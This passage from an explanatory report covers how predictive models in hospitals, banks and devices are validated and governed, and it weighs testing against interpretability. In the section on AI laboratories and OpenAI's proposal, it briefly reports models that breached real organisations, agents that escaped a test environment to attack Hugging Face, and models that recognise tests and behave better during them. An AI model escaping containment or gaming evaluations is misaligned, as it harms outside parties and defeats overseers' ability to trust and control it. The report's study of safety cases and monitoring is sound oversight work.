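In the hospital's records, the 30 patients who avoided sepsis because of the alerts look like false alarms. If treatment had prevented all 60 cases, every alert would look false. A hospital that relied on these records might switch off a model that was working well. If it instead retrained the model on these records, the new version could learn that patients like those 30 are at low risk, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective.

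Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt doctors to place orders that later help confirm the alert. Both effects can happen at the same hospital, so a change in measured accuracy is hard to interpret once doctors start acting on the alerts.

One solution is to hide a random tenth of the alerts. In this example, that would be about 30 alerts, including 6 for patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment. With their alerts hidden, all 6 would develop it, and the hospital would correctly estimate a positive predictive value of 20%. However, with only 30 hidden alerts, the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 39%. Hiding them would also lead to about three more cases of sepsis, which is hard to justify unless doctors don't know whether the alerts help.

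If they don't know, it may be better to introduce the alerts on randomly chosen wards first and compare how many patients develop sepsis on each ward. This would show whether the alerts prevent sepsis, which matters more than the model's accuracy, but it wouldn't measure that accuracy.

### How many hospitals check

Paige Nong and her colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 American hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Evaluation was more common among hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

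Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government report, added the results of the next year's survey. By then, 71% of hospitals used predictive models. The table covers only those hospitals:

| What they checked | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
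|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after installation | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, while the share that checked at least some barely changed. Nong's figure of 61% probably isn't comparable with the 82% for the following year. Her figures are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models, so she probably counted only those.

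In the 2024 results, 82% of hospitals said they had checked models for accuracy, 15% didn't know, and the remaining 3% or so said they had not checked any model. The person answering was typically the hospital's chief information officer, so "didn't know" generally meant that a senior person responsible for the hospital's computer systems could not say whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy.

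These figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. The hospitals reported on themselves, and "evaluating" a model could mean anything from a large study to a quick look at a supplier's dashboard. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size and location, but they couldn't adjust for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little to report.

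Hospitals with the fewest resources for checking models are less likely to use them. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems.

#### Who is responsible

About three-quarters of hospitals with models said several people or groups were accountable for evaluating the models, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special committee for predictive AI (66%) and department heads (60%). Several reviewers may catch more mistakes than one, but each may assume that another is doing the work. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where the law applies but nobody has clearly assigned the duties of monitoring and correcting a model.

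*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI projects. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model once it was in use. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. That conclusion is too strong, because a study that ends soon after launch may have no reason to describe later oversight. The finding can be true even though 79% of hospitals monitor at least some models, since an analyst can track a model's accuracy without doctors having a formal role. But doctors and nurses often see a model's mistakes first, and if they have nowhere to report them, the analyst may never find out.

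### What recalls reveal

Recalls are one of the few public records of AI devices that went wrong after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's database of recalls up to November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these.

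Companies issued 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five. About two-fifths of first recalls over five years therefore came in the first year, so a few devices with many recalls don't fully explain the pattern. Drift usually takes longer than a year to cause serious problems, so the timing suggests that many of these devices had faults from the start, some of which better testing before release could have caught.

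Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices with reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of those with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of the others would be. Lee and colleagues accounted for medical specialty, type of company and whether clearance came before 2020.

This is still only an association. Companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, and some may have validated a device without reporting it. Some of the faults may also have been outside the AI, since the FDA's list includes whole ultrasound machines and scanners. Validating the software would not have prevented the 27 recalls for physical or biochemical hazards.

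A recall also requires someone to notice the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also tend to sell more units and have more staff to investigate complaints, so their faults are more likely to be noticed. A faulty device that few hospitals use could stay on sale for years. The 6.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of devices with serious faults.

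Lee and colleagues propose that regulators either require tests on new patients before clearance or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies more data. The second option would let useful devices reach patients sooner, but the regulator would have to be willing to withdraw a popular product. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that very few devices have a registered trial, so expiring clearances would affect most of the market at first.

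### Who has to test, when and how independently

Regulators differ in how early they get involved. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts American aviation, where the regulator usually takes part early in developing a safety system, with the car industry, where it more often gets involved near the end. The report's committee wants less reliance on investigating accidents and more cases where manufacturers must show that a system is safe enough before many people use it.

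Rules for data-driven models also differ in who runs the tests and who checks the tester:

| Rules | Who tests | When | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | The bank, even if it bought the model | Usually before first use, then through monitoring | Experts with enough independence to be objective |
| FDA change plans | The device's maker | Before releasing each planned change | The FDA, which approves the plan in advance |
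| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer, while users monitor the system | Before sale and during use | An outside body for many regulated products, but usually nobody outside the company for other systems |

#### Banks

From 2011, American banks followed SR 11-7, a letter that the consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) describes as comprehensive and comparatively prescriptive. In April 2026, regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance gives banks more freedom to match the amount of checking to the importance of the model.

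The new guidance keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means that the people who criticise a model should have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. Influence is the condition most often missing outside banking. For example, a hospital analyst who finds a problem may have no power to switch the model off. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should tell users about the model's limits and restrict or closely monitor its use.

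However, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another bank regulator, announced plans to ask for information about how banks use these systems. In the meantime, banks have to decide for themselves how to check these systems.

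The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. When a lending model wrongly rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank may lose a little interest, but the applicant could lose a home. Laws against discrimination in lending cover some of these errors. A bank could still manage its own risk well without finding out how often its model makes them.

#### Medical devices

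The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what result is good enough. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner as long as sensitivity stays above a set level.

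Such plans make updates quicker, which helps patients when the current version is getting worse, and they set the pass mark before anyone has seen the result. But the maker runs the tests and could get a bad version through by testing repeatedly. Suppose the plan requires a sensitivity of at least 85% on 200 cases. A version with a true sensitivity of 83% would pass about one time in four. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as set a pass mark.

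The Karolinska researchers developed a framework called AEGIS for such decisions. According to Newsbeast, its preset rules determine whether a new version is approved, approved with conditions, referred to clinicians or rejected. A separate alarm signals when the version already in use may need review. Referral is useful because a new version might catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, and clinicians can judge better than a formula whether that is an improvement.

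None of this helps with models that the FDA does not review. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the IT company Cognizant, points out that Epic's sepsis model was one of these, so only hospitals' own governance applied to it. In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a non-binding framework for AI agents that do clinical work. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, doctors should keep reassessing how much authority an agent has as evidence about its performance comes in.

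#### The EU

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. These duties apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Developers of most stand-alone systems can do the assessment themselves. Many medical devices already need approval from an outside body, which will also assess the AI.

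The Act also gives duties to the organisations that use these systems, and Cognizant lists several of them. A hospital will have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately. It must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, which would be a clear improvement on four groups sharing the job informally. But a hospital that watches for incidents as required, without also validating the system on local patients, may not know how many cases the system misses.

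### AI laboratories and outside evaluators

When companies test the general-purpose models they develop, the tests themselves can be dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest of which took place in April. The failure was partly in the testing process. A mistake in setting up a test of a model that can take actions can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, whereas running a sepsis model on old records can't hurt a patient, even if the analysts do it badly.

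Developers therefore need to validate the test environment before putting a model in it. Someone who did not build the environment could check that it has no route to outside systems, and staff could watch for unexpected connections during the test. About three months passed between the earliest evaluation and the disclosure, which suggests that monitoring was weak, although some of that time may have been spent investigating.

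Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. A developer can release several models in a year, so an annual audit may come too late to affect a particular release. It could be more useful for checking the developer's testing process, including whether its test environments are properly isolated.

Embedded evaluators could work much faster. They come from outside organisations but work inside a company, where they can see its models and tests before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them whether or not its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match the commitment. So far these are promises, and no embedded evaluator seems to have published a finding under them.

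The value of embedded evaluators will depend on the terms they work under. If they see only the tests that a company selects, they could easily miss a problem like the misconfigured evaluations. They also need to be free to publish unfavorable findings, because a company with the right to approve reports before publication, as OpenAI had with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, could block a damaging one. Even freely published findings may come too late if the company can release a model before the evaluators finish. Bank guidance addresses this by asking for reviewers with enough standing to get a model changed. The equivalent for an embedded evaluator would be the right to delay a release. Companies would probably find that much harder to grant than office space and system access.

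## Does safe use require understanding, or is testing enough?

An evaluator who can delay a release needs to know what evidence would justify going ahead. People disagree about whether that evidence must include an explanation of how the model works, or whether good test results are enough.

### The argument for understanding

The case for requiring understanding can be put in four steps:

1. People who rely on a model in high-stakes use need justified confidence in how it will behave in conditions that nobody has tested.
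2. Testing justifies confidence only in conditions like the tested ones.
3. Knowing how a model works justifies confidence in other conditions too.
4. So high-stakes use requires knowing how the model works.

The asthma rule from the pneumonia project illustrates this argument well. Testing on held-out records could not reveal the danger of sending patients with asthma home, but doctors spotted it by reading the rule.

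One reply is that a hospital can avoid most untested conditions by limiting how it uses a model. It could, for example, run the model only on adults and only on images from scanners used in the test. But some changes don't appear in the model's inputs. A patient with asthma has the same record on admission whether they are about to be sent home or to intensive care.

The claim about testing is also too strict. If a model works at 20 hospitals picked at random, it probably works at most others of that kind, although it could still fail at up to 14% of them. It also isn't obvious what counts as "like the tested ones". Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient give about a million combinations, so a test on 10,000 patients covers at most 1% of them. People still apply the results to the other 99% because they assume that most of the differences don't matter. That assumption comes from knowing something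 about the disease, so even testing depends on some understanding, though much less than a full account of the model.

The claim that understanding extends to more cases than testing is the weakest of the three. Someone who can read a model knows what it will predict for a new kind of patient, but whether the prediction is right depends on the disease and the treatment. The three-marker rule from Wuhan was readable and agreed with medical knowledge, but it still failed in Dutch patients. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous only because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, and someone without that knowledge might have mistaken it for a discovery.

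### The case from medicine

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to use both because patients got better.

Some treatments with a convincing explanation turned out to be useless or harmful. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed the theory was wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped their trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

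A bridge engineer can explain a design because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, so their explanations are less reliable than a good trial. Insisting on explanations can also lead to avoidable deaths. If an opaque model catches 85% of cancers and a readable one catches 80%, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss 50 more of every 1,000 cancers.

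Defenders of testing also argue that the mistake in the asthma case was to use predictions of who would die under the usual care to decide who could safely go home. They conclude that hospitals should validate a model for the exact decision it will inform and forbid other uses. That is good advice, but validating the decision to send patients home would have meant sending some home. If the trial had included patients with asthma, they could have died before anyone noticed the problem, whereas reading the rule did not put patients at risk.

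Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel make a similar case for regulators. They argue that validation is more practical for complex systems because it tests outcomes rather than inner processes, and that poor explanations can make people trust bad advice. They call a system that is reliable but unexplained "valid-opaque", and consider it safer than one that is explainable but not fully validated. This is true by definition, since a valid-opaque system has already been shown to work. It is harder to decide whether a given opaque model belongs in that category.

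They also caution that validation should not become an excuse for secrecy, and that developers should still make systems explainable where the cost is reasonable and the benefit large. They leave open how well anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

### How far the drug analogy holds

The comparison with drugs is good for some models and poor for others:

| | A drug | A narrow model with fixed weights | A language model with frequent updates |
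|---|---|---|---|
| The product | The same molecule everywhere | The same until the next update | May change every few months |
| Conditions of use | Change slowly, because human bodies do | Change as hospitals alter their scanners, treatments and records | Change whenever people find a new use |
| Possible follow-up | Decades | Perhaps a few years | Often only months |
| Recognising a trial | Impossible | Very unlikely | Sometimes possible |

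Even for drugs, trial results don't perfectly predict what happens in later use. Antibiotics stop working as bacteria become resistant, and patients may behave differently because they are in a trial. Researchers can account for the patients' behaviour by giving some of them a placebo. But a language model, unlike a drug, might recognise a test and behave better during it, and a placebo group would not reveal this.

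Doctors know some things about a drug even when its mechanism is unknown. They can't fully explain lithium's effect on mood, but they know its chemical composition and can measure how much is in a patient's blood. No equivalent measurement shows whether a language model is close to a dangerous error.

Drugs also have to pass much harder tests than most models do. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there. By contrast, fewer than 1% of the AI devices cleared by the FDA had a peer-reviewed paper from a registered trial. Anyone who uses the drug analogy to defend opaque models should want far more trials than companies now run.

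### Equal scores and false explanations

When two models score the same on a test and only one is readable, it makes sense to choose the readable one, because models with equal scores can behave differently in new conditions and a reader might notice why. Suppose one in ten models with such scores hides a dangerous rule, and careful reviewers find 60% of these rules. If they read the model and find nothing, the chance that it hides one falls from 10% to about 4%. If nobody reads it, the chance stays at 10%, and the readable model is no safer than the opaque one.

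Rudin's argument already covers cases like this, where the models are equally accurate. The choice is harder when the opaque model is more accurate, because the result for patients also depends on whether doctors act on the warnings. In an invented example, an opaque model catches 88 of 100 cases and doctors act on 75% of its correct warnings, so they treat 66 patients. A readable model catches only 80, but doctors act on 90% of its correct warnings, so they treat 72. Real figures could favor the opaque model instead. A hospital could find out by running a trial of doctors using each model, so even this argument for readability depends on testing.

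An explanation can be convincing but false. A sepsis model might raise an alert that the display attributes to the patient's high lactate, when the model is actually responding to the code for her ward, where the hospital puts its sickest patients. The doctor checks the lactate, finds it high, and trusts the model a little more. This goes on for months, because patients on that ward usually do have high lactate. Then the hospital moves its sickest patients to another ward, and the model starts to miss them.

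The doctor felt she understood the model, and her experience kept reinforcing that feeling. Without the explanation, she might have been more careful. An analyst could have exposed the error with a test, by changing the ward code and running the model again. An explanation therefore needs validation as much as the model does.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, in reply to critics, that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand what a system does, make better decisions with it, and justify those decisions. An approximation that is right about most patients could well do this. But being able to justify a decision is a doubtful benefit unless someone has checked the explanation, because the doctor in the example could also have justified her decision.

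### What safety engineers do instead

The four-step argument assumes that understanding the model is the only way to make up for the limits of testing, but engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants have other ways.

Some developers limit the conditions in which a system may operate. Waymo's taxis, for example, drive only where the company has mapped the roads. Such limits make tests more relevant to actual use, provided that the system or its operators can tell when it is outside them.

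Engineers also add backups, so that one failure doesn't cause harm. If a sepsis model misses 20% of cases and nurses' regular checks independently miss 25%, the two together would miss 5%. But their misses probably aren't independent, because sepsis is hard for both to detect in some patients. If nurses miss 60% of the cases that the model misses, the two together miss 12%. That share could rise if nurses began to check less carefully because they trusted the alerts.

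The third tool is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It divides a claim about safety into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, which can include test results, a readable rule or a backup. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part of the argument instead of judging a large set of documents.

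*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most capable AI models, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer could explain this well even if nobody could interpret the model's inner workings, as long as the developer had strong enough evidence of other kinds.

### What machine learning still lacks

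The National Academies' 2025 report concludes that government guidance on machine learning has progressed but cannot by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. It calls for new standards, regulations and testing methods. Some would apply to every industry and others to only one, and regulators would have to make them fit together. The report also notes that standards and regulations take a long time to write, which is a problem when models change every few months.

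Many industries require a manufacturer to test and recertify a system after a software update, but the National Academies expect these rules will need to expand to cover retraining and changes in the conditions of use. The Academies consider current methods adequate for some kinds of machine learning, but possibly not for generative AI.

In medical imaging, hospitals commonly use software that advises a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient, whereas many other safety-critical fields expect the maker to show before deployment that a system is safe without relying on a person to catch its mistakes. The National Academies also suggest boards similar to those that review medical experiments, which would examine a plan to use machine learning in a safety-critical system before work begins and again as the plan develops.

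The National Academies also want researchers to stop judging an algorithm's performance in isolation. Better algorithms would help too. George Pappas, an associate dean at the University of Pennsylvania, told Gaulin, writing for Lab Manager, that there is a "critical gap" between how machine learning performs and what people expect of a safety-critical system.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that staff using a new model for long tasks saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

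On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. It acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity.

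The documentation would cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone else would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to reply. Any senior reviewer could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, training would pause automatically.

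The dissent report may be the most useful part, because people who want a run to go ahead are likely to find their own argument convincing. The vetoes are weaker than they appear, because everyone who holds one works for the company. The proposal also has a large gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that it covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The proposal does ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set the level of recognition that would block a run.

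By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The paper said the Hugging Face incident had shown why developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain a highly capable model, and it described several layers of protection in case one failed.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with four outside organisations, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess claims like the one that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may explain how the removal affects the conclusion, though readers would still have to take part of the conclusion on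 trust.

### A safety case for a sepsis model

Suppose a hospital wants to use a sepsis model like Epic's second version, tuned on local patients. The top claim might be that the model is safe enough to use on adult wards as an extra prompt, while nurses carry on with their usual checks. The next two levels could look like this:

| Main claim | Supporting claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
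| The alerts are accurate enough | The model catches at least 60% of cases here | A test on local records | Good at a large hospital, but thin at one with about 100 cases a year |
| | It works for each major group of patients | The same test, split by group | Thin, because each group has few cases |
| The alerts do more good than harm | They arrive before doctors would have acted | The times of orders in patients' records | Mixed, since the typical warning ranged from 2 to 10 hours across four health systems |
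| | Patients do better with the alerts | Before-and-after results for another model in children | Very thin |
| Patients without an alert are still protected | Nurses keep up their usual checks | A written procedure and spot checks | Thin, because habits may change after months of alerts |
| The hospital will notice if the model gets worse | Staff monitor it and can switch it off | Weekly alert counts and reviews of cases | Good for a sudden failure, but thin for a slow decline |

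The model catches only 60% of cases, so the top claim depends heavily on the nurses. Better test scores would do little to strengthen that part of the argument. Auditing the nurses' checks every few months would probably help more.

None of the claims requires anyone to understand the model, but understanding could support one of them. If the hospital has only 15 cases of sepsis among cancer patients, testing can't show much about how well the model works for them. A doctor who could read how the model treats signs of cancer might spot a serious mistake. So whether a hospital needs a readable model depends partly on how much other evidence it can get.

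### What different uses require

Testing is enough when a model does one narrow job, doesn't change, is used on cases like those in the test, and makes mistakes often enough to count. AI support for breast screening is a good example, because a large randomised trial tested the software together with the radiologists who use it. A hospital would still need to monitor the software and repeat some tests after an update. Testing alone is not enough when the main worry is a one-in-a-million disaster, since by the rule of three it would take 3 million trials without a failure to show that the disaster is rarer than that.

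For decisions based on tables of named facts, such as lending or early release from prison, developers can often build a readable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one, and they should usually choose the readable one. Testing is also weaker in these uses than in breast screening, because nobody finds out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid or whether a person kept in prison would have reoffended. If an opaque model is clearly more accurate, its advocates should have to show that the gain holds in a realistic trial and outweighs the risk of hidden faults.

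Neither testing nor understanding is yet enough for a general-purpose model that can change prescriptions, move money or run code without approval. Such a model meets far more situations than anyone can test, may detect some of the tests, and may change before a long trial is over. Methods for examining its internals are too incomplete to make up for these weaknesses in testing. For now, its users have to rely mainly on limits and backups. For example, a hospital could let the model draft prescriptions, as long as the model cannot issue them and a pharmacist approves each one. But a pharmacist who has to approve 60 drafts an hour has only a minute for each, so the hospital shouldn't count on her to catch a subtle mistake.
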